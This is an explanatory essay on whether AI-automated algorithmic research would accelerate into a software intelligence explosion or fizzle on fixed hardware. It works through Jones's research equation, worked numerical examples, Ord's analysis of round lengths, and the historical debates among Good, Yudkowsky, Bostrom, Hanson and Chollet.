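# Will algorithmic progress run out or accelerate after transformative AI, and does further progress need more hardware?

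## The question, and what is needed to follow it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods for building and running AI systems, as distinct from growth in the number or quality of computer chips. For most of the field's history, human researchers found nearly all such improvements. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, each improvement also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, to look for the next improvement.

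It is unclear whether that loop will speed up or slow down. Progress on a fixed stock of chips will gradually slow if good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, but it will accelerate, even without new hardware, if the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

### What an algorithm contributes

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Building one takes data, chips and an algorithm. The data supply the examples. The chips do the arithmetic, which the field calls compute and counts in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). The algorithm determines how the numbers connect, how each example changes them during training, and how the finished network runs, so an inefficient algorithm can use an enormous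 amount of arithmetic and learn little.

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the non-profit research group Forethought. OpenAI counted arithmetic operations rather than hours or dollars, so the figure does not include gains from faster or cheaper chips.

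Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so it doubles when the same result takes half the compute. The image-recognition gain is five to six doublings, or one about every 16 months. Algorithmic progress is growth in algorithmic efficiency. It can come from better network designs and training methods, but also from better ways of choosing or generating data and of running a trained model, for instance by giving it tools. Collecting more data of the same sort does not count.

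The measure suits improvements that let AI do an existing task with less compute, but much of what makes AI useful is its ability to do tasks that earlier systems could not do at all. Forethought's example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation. Nobody knows how many doublings that change was equivalent to. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson assumes that old algorithms could have reached any new capability given enough compute, so that one can ask how much they would have needed. He rightly lists this assumption among the limitations of his framework, because the ratio is undefined if no amount of compute would have been enough.

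Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with the algorithms of 2025 may be worth ten with those of 2020, so a developer who adopts the newer algorithms on the same chips has ten times the effective compute. Developers can increase physical compute by spending more or by getting chips that do more computing per dollar, and they can increase algorithmic efficiency by finding better algorithms. The question of whether algorithmic progress can accelerate alone is whether it would speed up if spending and chips stayed fixed.

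### What the chips are for

AI developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces the models they release. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly through smaller or shorter training runs, before developers use them in a large run. Inference compute runs trained models, including those that answer customers' questions and, once AI can do research, those that work as AI researchers.

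The chips that train a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough calculation. Suppose training a human-level AI takes 10³² FLOP, measured in terms of 2020 algorithms, and lasts four months, and one copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to match a human researcher. A tenth of the same chips could then run about 100 million copies. Davidson calls these assumptions conservative but warns against trusting the exact numbers, and each input could be wrong by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The result is large because training takes far more computing per second than running a single copy does, which is more certain than the inputs.

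All of these uses compete for the same hardware. Chips that are running AI researchers can't also test the researchers' ideas, and 100 million researchers who share a few experiments may achieve much less than one would expect from their number. Efficiency gains in one use also don't always carry over to another. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model may not change the compute needed to run it, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can support.

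Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Davidson gives the example of a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. He also distinguishes what AI can do from what it has done to the economy, since regulation, missing equipment or caution can delay the economic effects by years. The loop depends on AI's ability to do AI research, which a system could have while economic statistics still look ordinary.

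### The loop and its two outcomes

When AI systems do the research, a better algorithm effectively adds researchers, which doesn't happen when the researchers are human. Suppose a stock of chips runs 1,000 AI researchers, and a year of their work doubles algorithmic efficiency, for running models as well as for training them. Each researcher now needs half the compute, so the same chips can run 2,000.

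How long the second doubling takes depends on how much harder it is than the first. If it takes exactly twice as much work, 2,000 researchers finish it in another year and the pace holds steady. If it takes three times as much, they need eighteen months, and if it takes one and a half times as much, they need nine months. The example leaves out, among other things, that researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need chips, and new models take time to train. But the pace depends mainly on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and in the simplest models that depends on a single number, the returns to research.

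In a fizzle, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, with compute held fixed, takes longer than the one before. Growth is hyperexponential, or super-exponential as some writers call it, when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time. Exactly steady exponential growth lies between the two, and Davidson sets it aside as a knife-edge case. On a chart where every doubling covers the same vertical distance, steady growth is a straight line, a fizzle flattens, and hyperexponential growth curves upwards.

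"Fizzle" and "hyperexponential growth" can both describe less dramatic changes than the names suggest. In a fizzle, progress slows but continues. If the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in eight years. Hyperexponential growth can also be mild, since each doubling may be only a few per cent shorter than the last.

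Some hyperexponential curves have a finite-time singularity, which means that, mathematically, they reach infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on, with each taking half as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into one year. Other hyperexponential curves accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. This happens if the doublings take twelve months, then six, then four, then three (a year divided by one, two, three, four, and so on), because their total time grows without limit.

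No real algorithm becomes infinitely efficient. Davidson expects that even a loop that starts out accelerating would run into worsening returns and fizzle. How long the acceleration lasts therefore matters as much as whether it starts.

### Why the difference matters

Developers can use a new algorithm on all their existing chips almost at once. A new chip design has to be manufactured, which may first require new equipment or a new factory. If software progress can accelerate without more hardware, it avoids these delays, and AI may go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in months to a few years. Davidson's report describes algorithmic efficiency rising by many orders of magnitude within months.

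If the loop dies out, progress slows to the pace set by chip-making and investment. Davidson guessed that even after investors grasp what AI is worth, world spending on AI compute would double only every three years or so. He based this on the chip industry's revenue growth, the time it takes to build a factory, and how fast munitions production expands in wartime. Progress need not be slow by ordinary standards, since AI could help design better chips, and a growing stock of chips would keep algorithmic research moving too.

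Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling hardware, for example by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for models above a certain amount of training compute. Fast algorithmic progress would make such thresholds obsolete, since dangerous capabilities would need less and less compute. It would also widen small leads, so a company a few months ahead of its rivals when the loop starts could soon be far ahead in capability.

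The main dispute is whether fixed hardware permits this. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argues in Transformer's article *When AI starts writing itself* that automating AI research would be useful but could not by itself drive enormous gains, because the research also needs compute and energy. Davidson thinks a software-only acceleration is plausible, but in the same article he calls limited compute "the strongest objection" to it. Forethought adds that if every new generation of AI needs months of training, each cycle of AI building better AI will take at least that long unless training runs get shorter.

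### From Good's argument to Davidson's two cases

The idea of a self-improving loop is much older than current AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

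The conclusion does not follow from those premises. They establish that the machine can make a better machine, but not how much better or how long the work takes. Each generation could improve on the last and still take longer to produce, which would be a fizzle. Good's argument also groups chips and algorithms together as "the design of machines", so it doesn't show whether the explosion would have to wait for factories. Decades later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opened a long paper by quoting Good's paragraph. The paper recast the subject as a question about growth rates, asking how much more intelligence results from using intelligence to produce it, and labelled this an open problem.

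Davidson's 2023 report, which credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas, supplied the labels now in use. In a "software singularity", or "software only singularity", doublings of algorithmic efficiency come faster and faster on a fixed amount of computing, while in a "software fizzle" they come more and more slowly. Forethought calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with compute and human labour held fixed. That name is safer because it does not suggest that anything goes to infinity.

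### Three claims that often run together

People who say AI will improve itself may mean that AI helps with AI research, that AI does all of it, or that progress then keeps accelerating without outside inputs. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

AI systems already assist the companies that build them by writing code, analysing papers and generating training data. How much this assistance can achieve depends on the tasks left to people. In Davidson's model of automation, if AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half and total output at least doubles. But under his best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output, the gain stops at about eightfold, no matter how many AI systems run. He applies the same logic to research.

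Full automation removes that ceiling, because AI systems could then replace any remote worker in AI research and development. Forethought argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster. But progress could jump in speed once and then slow down over a long period. In Davidson's simulations, algorithmic efficiency is almost always doubling in under six months by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, including in runs where the loop later fizzles. These simulations leave out the limits that experiments impose.

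Self-sustained acceleration is the strongest claim and the hardest to test. AI companies have been adding staff and chips while AI has taken over more of the work, and any of these can speed up progress. Faster progress therefore supports the claim only if the speedup is larger than the extra staff and chips can explain.

No single kind of evidence is sufficient to answer the question. Growth theory gives the conditions under which a loop accelerates, and historical records, experiments and observation of AI developers show how far those conditions hold. Calibrated models quantify the loop, and known limits bound how far algorithms can improve. Simulations and expert forecasts estimate how long the transition would take.

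## Theory: when a research loop accelerates and when it fizzles

Several recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for human inventors. In many growth models of the early 1990s, a country with more researchers grew faster for as long as it employed them. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that data from industrialised economies did not fit that prediction. In his model, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, among other things, so sustained growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising.

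### Jones's equation

Applied to AI research, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The other three symbols are constants.

δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. If a company gives its staff better debugging tools and everyone gets through twice as much work, δ doubles. Progress then comes in half the time, but a curve that flattened before still flattens.

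λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. Twice as many researchers rarely make progress twice as fast, because two teams may test the same change to a network without knowing it, or one team may sit waiting for another's code. If λ were 1, nothing would go to waste. At 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, and ten times the staff raises it about fourfold.

β (beta) is the difficulty parameter, and it is easiest to understand after dividing both sides of the equation by A. The left side then becomes a percentage growth rate:

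(dA/dt) / A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve a lower rate of efficiency growth as algorithms improve. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that rate by 29%, and a hundredfold improvement cuts it to a tenth. For example, an AI team can save a lot of compute the first time it stores a network's numbers with fewer digits. Once every model does this, the next saving of the same size may take a new network design.

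There is good evidence from other fields that β is above zero. Keeping computer chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2020 as in the early 1970s, according to a study by Jones, Nick Bloom and others summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

So progress slows if the research workforce stays the same size. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months, the first ten doublings take nearly 19 years in total.

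A growing workforce can prevent the slowdown. Growth in A stays steady if the labour term, L^λ, grows at the same rate as the difficulty term, A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from human work, before AI has taken over the research.

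Researchers estimating r have to be careful about what they count as effort. When a workforce grows at a steady rate, its cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so using either workforce size or cumulative effort gives r = λ/β. But a team of constant size accumulates effort without adding duplication, and over a long period its efficiency doubles 1/β times per doubling of cumulative effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, someone who studied such a team would estimate r at 1.33 when it is actually 0.8, and would wrongly conclude that the loop accelerates.

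### Putting AI in the place of the researchers

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent models turn this equation into a loop. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it:

L = C × A

If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

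dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and, after dividing by A, the growth rate is δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C fixed, only the last term can change. It rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and it falls if λ is smaller.

Each doubling of A therefore doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1.

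Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one can be used to tell whether the loop accelerates, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Ord traces the substitution to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who both imagined AI labour speeding up the improvement of chips.

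In this model, the amount of compute affects how fast the loop runs but not whether it accelerates. With λ at 0.6, ten times as many chips make the loop run about four times as fast. The extra chips don't change the exponent on A, so a loop that would have fizzled still does, but from a higher starting speed.

If the loop would fizzle by itself but compute grows at a steady rate, growth in efficiency settles at the rate where the extra chips exactly offset the rising difficulty. By the same algebra as before, that rate is r/(1−r) times the growth rate of compute. With r at 0.8, efficiency doubles four times for every doubling of compute. If research compute doubled every three years, as Davidson guessed for world spending on AI compute, efficiency would double every nine months. With r at 0.5, it would double every three years, as fast as compute. So a loop that can't accelerate alone may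 still need very little new hardware to keep up a fast pace, provided r is not far below 1.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has just taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed, the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three months, and λ is 0.6.

If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 22 months. Because the doubling times keep shrinking by the same proportion, the model diverges at about 45 months, which is called a finite-time singularity.

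If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before. The first ten doublings take 50 months, and the eleventh takes 8.5 months, nearly three times as long as the first. This table gives the total efficiency gain in both cases and in the steady case between them.

| Months since the start | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23-fold | 16-fold | 11-fold |
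| 24 | 2,150-fold | 256-fold | 66-fold |
| 36 | 12-million-fold | 4,096-fold | 270-fold |
| 48 | the model has diverged | 65,536-fold | 860-fold |

An observer with rough measurements might not be able to tell which of the three loops was running until the second year, when the accelerating loop would already be far ahead.

The fizzle still produces a thousandfold gain in about four years. A human workforce of constant size, facing the same difficulty and also taking three months for its first doubling, would need 66 years. Replacing the humans with software that multiplies as it improves therefore speeds up progress enormously, even when r is below 1. Forethought also considers a faster case, in which the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, and progress slows considerably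 after that. Forethought judges this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of leading systems in 2025, including gains from more and better chips, except that the systems improving here could already do all of AI research.

The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates or fizzles, but how quickly it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Forethought's calculation leaves out duplication, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take 11% less time than the one before, rather than 7% less. People who agree on r can therefore differ by a year or more on when the thousandfold gain arrives.

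Forethought suggests that growth could stay exactly steady, with r at 1, if people put up barriers when progress feels too fast and take them down when it feels too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

### How far to trust the equation

The A in the equation measures efficiency, so when r is above 1, the number of AI researchers explodes. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines gains in efficiency and intelligence. That is reasonable, but the model is a lower bound only if the rest of the equation holds, and the equation counts the chips that run the researchers while omitting those used to test their ideas.

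Using the equation L = C × A also means assuming that doubling efficiency exactly doubles research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and divides the loop into two links, from algorithmic efficiency to AI capabilities and from capabilities back to research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds m% to research labour, rather than the 1% in the simple model, the condition for acceleration changes from λ > β to m × λ > β.

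Small changes in m can reverse the result of the worked example. The loop with r at 0.8 would accelerate if m were above 1.25, and the one with r at 1.2 would fizzle if m were below about 0.83. m could be low because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model, but not to run it, adds no copies. It could be high because developers can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, and one more capable researcher may accomplish more than two ordinary ones.

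That last possibility points to a bigger assumption, that enough weak researchers are as good as a strong one. With λ at 0.6, a thousand copies make progress 63 times as fast as one copy. This may be about right for work that divides into many small trials, but it would be badly wrong for a problem that needs an idea none of the copies can have. A thousand average mathematics students won't necessarily find a proof that one great mathematician would.

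Forethought handles this by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. The equation then still applies, but nobody has a reliable way to convert capability improvements into equivalent doublings of efficiency.

A related but smaller concern is that the first AI systems that can do all of AI research might be very inefficient at it. Forethought considers systems that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million of them do the work of a few thousand people. This inefficiency reduces δ in the equation, which makes the early doublings slower, perhaps much slower, but doesn't affect whether later ones speed up.

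Forethought gives some reasons why difficulty should follow a power of A. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and a typical idea improves efficiency proportionally rather than by a fixed amount. If the problems in a field also vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative work should produce about the same number of doublings in performance. Aerospace, shipbuilding and solar panels have followed curves of this shape, in some cases for decades, but those curves relate costs to the number of units produced, not to research. Forethought concedes that a mistake here could overturn its analysis.

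Even if the form is right, λ and β may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues let them vary, because research can run short of an input that doesn't grow with the others, such as human judgement, data or compute for experiments. A loop may then accelerate for a while and fizzle later. Suppose β in the worked example is 0.5 for the first five doublings and 0.75 from then on. The acceleration ends after 13 months, when the gain is 32-fold. The thousandfold gain still arrives after about 27 months, only five months later than if the acceleration had continued. Over a range like this, a high starting speed matters more than whether r stays favourable.

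The date of divergence, 45 months in the example, is the model's least reliable result. When growth follows a fixed power of A, every accelerating loop reaches infinity at a definite time, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for instance because they pick up a little from one another's work, the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A). Growth is then faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. When a loop fizzles in the power-law model, A still keeps rising forever, however small r is, so modelers have to add any ceiling separately.

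Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out that a curve runs off to infinity, because that depends on how hard improvements are at every level of A, including levels nobody has reached. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against. It is easier to tell whether progress is currently speeding up, but the measurements are rough, and the worked example goes from an explosion to a fizzle when β changes by a quarter.

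### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the returns to intelligence

In late 2008, well before the recent models, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these returns at length in writing. Their debate was later published as a book. After the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) named the disputed quantity "the returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its radiation doubled every two minutes. Some of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the radiation would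 have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, and k and r measure different things. With a constant k above 1, a reactor's chain reaction grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate. In Jones's equation, a steady percentage rate corresponds to an r of exactly 1. Self-improvement could therefore "go critical" in Fermi's sense without accelerating.

Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" is harsher than the fizzles in the worked example. In the argument he sets out for it, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so work w yields a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting the gain hardly helps. If w is 100, the gain is 4.61, using the natural logarithm. Adding that to the original work raises the gain only to 4.65, where it stays in further rounds. In this scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician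 John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

The argument depends heavily on the unit used to measure performance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly for years on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Logarithmic returns in rating points can therefore be power-law returns in playing strength. In Jones's model, A has a definite unit, which avoids this ambiguity but introduces the problems of measuring efficiency instead of intelligence.

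Yudkowsky's argument for the opposite case, an explosion, starts from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take evolution ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though the later step brought large gains in ability. This suggests that greater intelligence does not become exponentially harder to reach. He admits that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection rather than research, and natural selection doesn't search for improvements the way an engineer does.

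His other argument is more relevant to AI. Humans have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or reprogram. An AI system could reinvest such gains in its own intelligence. In Jones's terms, A has not fed back into the quality of L in human history, so we can learn about β from that history but little about the link from better algorithms to better researchers.

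In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the design effort going into it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from people, but past a certain point most of it comes from the system itself, so effort rises with intelligence. If the two rise in proportion, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, which is the case in Jones's equation where λ and β are both 1. Growth accelerates beyond that only if recalcitrance falls.

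Bostrom thought AI systems might well be easy to improve around human level, for several reasons. One missing insight might hold up a project, which would then leap ahead on finding it. A system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb much of the world's written knowledge. Its developers might also have far more hardware available than it was using. These are good reasons to expect jumps, but most of these gains can be made only once. Developers now train their models on much of the public internet from the start, which leaves less to gain from reading later. One-time gains raise A, or lower β over some stretch. For acceleration to last, improvements have to stay easy enough to find after these gains are used up.

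### Hanson's and Chollet's objections

In papers from 1998, Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers do skilled human work, and concluded that it might double in size within months. But in the debate he disputed that one project could produce such growth by itself. He argued that progress consists mostly of many small innovations from all over the economy, and that any single team depends on others for nearly all of them.

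In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the name "intelligence combustion" for the view that AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy as it took on more of the work. The argument is that world economic growth has been roughly exponential for decades, and the people producing it are already intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries. On this view, moving from brains to computer chips gives no reason to expect a different curve. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair account of his position.

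Hanson's point is that L in the equation includes everybody else's labour. As long as a company's own AI researchers supply a small part of the relevant labour, doubling their number barely changes the total, and the loop inside the company is weak. This was a strong objection to the scenario of one clever program in a basement. It is weaker for AI research if a single developer can run millions of copies of a capable system, because those copies could outnumber all the human specialists in the field. The objection remains strong for whatever the copies can't make themselves, above all new chips.

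François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked the idea of an explosion more broadly in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that what a brain or program can achieve depends on its body, its surroundings and the culture it draws on, so intelligence isn't a quantity it has on its own. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, whose discoveries produce better instruments and methods for making more discoveries. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He concluded that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from the outside world keep such systems to linear progress, or to an S-shaped curve that levels off.

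Yudkowsky published a reply that December. He disputed the claim that intelligence is specific to a particular setting, arguing that human brains evolved for life on the savannah but have coped with environments nothing like it. His earlier point about brains also applies to the example of science. Scientists got better tools and their numbers grew, but they were no more intelligent in 2000 than in 1900, so part of the loop that matters for AI was missing.

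Jones's equation predicts constant progress when a human research workforce grows exponentially, and this is compatible with an r well above 1. Between the early 1970s and the Bloom study, the number of chip researchers rose a little over four doublings while chip density doubled about twenty times. Density therefore doubled roughly five times per doubling of researchers, even though chips are one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find. On a logarithmic chart, this growth in density is a straight line, which could be described as linear progress in return for exponential effort. Chollet's observation shows that β is above zero, but he would need to show that β is larger than λ to conclude that a loop of AI researchers would fizzle.

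His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the values of λ and β. If research needs several inputs and the loop multiplies only one of them, the others will eventually hold it back, whatever the initial returns to labour. With a fixed stock of chips, the most obvious bottleneck is compute for experiments.

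## Theory: how the time per round limits acceleration

Jones's equation also assumes that a better algorithm adds research labour as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a developer first has to test the improvement, train a model with it and deploy that model, which can take months. Ord argues that this delay makes a finite-time singularity much harder to reach than recent models suggest, though growth could still accelerate.

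### Acceleration without a singularity

Efficiency, A, reaches infinity at a definite date only if the total time needed to pass through every level of A is finite. If f(A) is the speed of progress when efficiency is A, each small step upwards takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), and the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. This total is finite for f(A) = A^1.1, as in the worked example with r at 1.2, but infinite for f(A) = A × log(A), Ord's example of acceleration without a singularity.

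The second formula gives double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. A's doubling time halves every year. A singularity requires even faster growth, such as a doubling time that halves with every doubling.

When improvement is continuous, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. A speed proportional to A^1.001 already leads to a singularity, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push a feedback loop out of that range. When improvement comes in separate rounds, however, he finds that acceleration without a singularity is the normal case.

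### Improvement in rounds

Ord compares the feedback loop in AI research to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. In each step, the sound crosses the room, enters the microphone and comes out louder. At a distance of 30 metres, a step takes about a tenth of a second, so listeners may not notice the steps and a continuous model works well. The steps in AI research, by contrast, can last months or years.

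He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes, and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. His theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

Suppose the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, so that all of them finish within two years. If each round adds 1 to A, then A passes every level before the two years are up. But if the gains shrink as fast as the rounds do (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), A rises by only 2 in total.

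Now suppose that every round takes at least a month. At most twelve can finish in a year, so if each gain is finite, the total gain is too. Even if each round multiplied efficiency by a million, the gain after a year would be at most 10⁷², which is implausibly large but finite. Infinite progress in a finite time may be impossible even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so infinitely many can't finish by any date.

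The proof is short and hard to dispute, but its practical importance is easy to overestimate. In one of Ord's own comparisons, the loop without a singularity is the greater concern for anyone planning for the next decade. In that loop, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. In the other loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Its singularity arrives after about a century, and A only triples in the first 25 months.

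The accelerating loop in the worked example gives a less extreme comparison. The original calculation increased the research workforce continuously. Suppose instead that developers upgrade their AI researchers only at the end of each round, so improvements found during a round add no labour until the next.

| Length of each round | Time to a thousandfold gain | Gain after 45 months |
|---|---|---|
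| No delay | 22 months | infinite |
| One month | 25 months | about a billionfold |
| Three months | 30 months | about 1.3-millionfold |

The delay removes the singularity, and with three-month rounds the thousandfold gain arrives eight months later. Progress still accelerates in all three cases because each round starts with a larger workforce and achieves more than the last.

Doubling times therefore can't show whether a singularity is coming. In the lower two rows, the doubling time keeps falling towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern held for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold. The pattern doesn't lead to a singularity, although a forecaster used to the power-law models would expect one.

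### Four phases

Ord doubts that rounds can become arbitrarily short. If rounds have a minimum length, he thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. In the first, human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential at human speed. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, rounds shorten towards machine speed, and the growth rate rises, making growth hyperexponential. In the third, rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than in the first phase. In the fourth, improvements run out and progress reaches a plateau, whose height depends on limits to algorithms, hardware and data.

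Progress in the third phase can be extremely fast. If every round doubles efficiency, shortening each round from a year to a month raises the annual gain from twofold to 4,096-fold.

But growth in this phase is steady partly because Ord assumes, for simplicity, that each round improves A by the same proportion. Ord notes that other patterns are possible. In the table above, growth accelerates even though the rounds have a fixed length, because the proportional gain rises from round to round. If that gain fell instead, progress would begin to slow as soon as the rounds stopped shortening. A minimum round time rules out a singularity, but whether growth then speeds up, holds steady or slows still depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

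Ord also warns that progress could be very fast even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve didn't change, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What an infinite score would mean

Most published trends in AI use capability scores. Like chess ratings, these scores are ambiguous because progress that is exponential on one scale can be linear on another. Taking logarithms likewise turns double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Two people who use different scales could therefore agree on every fact about a series of models and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

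A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, because when a number goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. But it disappears on a measure with a maximum, such as reliability. A system that makes one mistake per hundred tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes a mistake per million tasks is 99.9999% reliable. If the average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date, reliability only reaches 100%, which is not impossible.

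Ord considers the time horizon published by METR, a research group that tests AI models, a measure of roughly this kind. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete half the time. An infinite horizon could mean only that a model is perfectly reliable on the routine professional computer work in METR's tests. The same model might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

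Similarly, an explosion in efficiency could end with AI still worse than people at some kinds of work. Developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on problems with checkable answers. Where there is no clean way to rate answers, Ord isn't sure that current methods would produce a capable system even with unlimited compute.

### Gain, difficulty and delay

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences treats delay separately from the strength of the self-improvement loop. A small extra improvement makes later research more productive, which he calls recursive gain, but it also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones, which he calls hardening of the frontier. Gain divided by hardening gives a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. The effect of the extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle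 if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Burtsev counts only the gain that remains after the whole development process. If AI systems propose good changes but the developer can't evaluate them or build them into the next model, the realised gain is low. If none of the gain is lost in the process and Jones's equation holds, the gain is λ and the hardening is β, so the reproduction number equals r.

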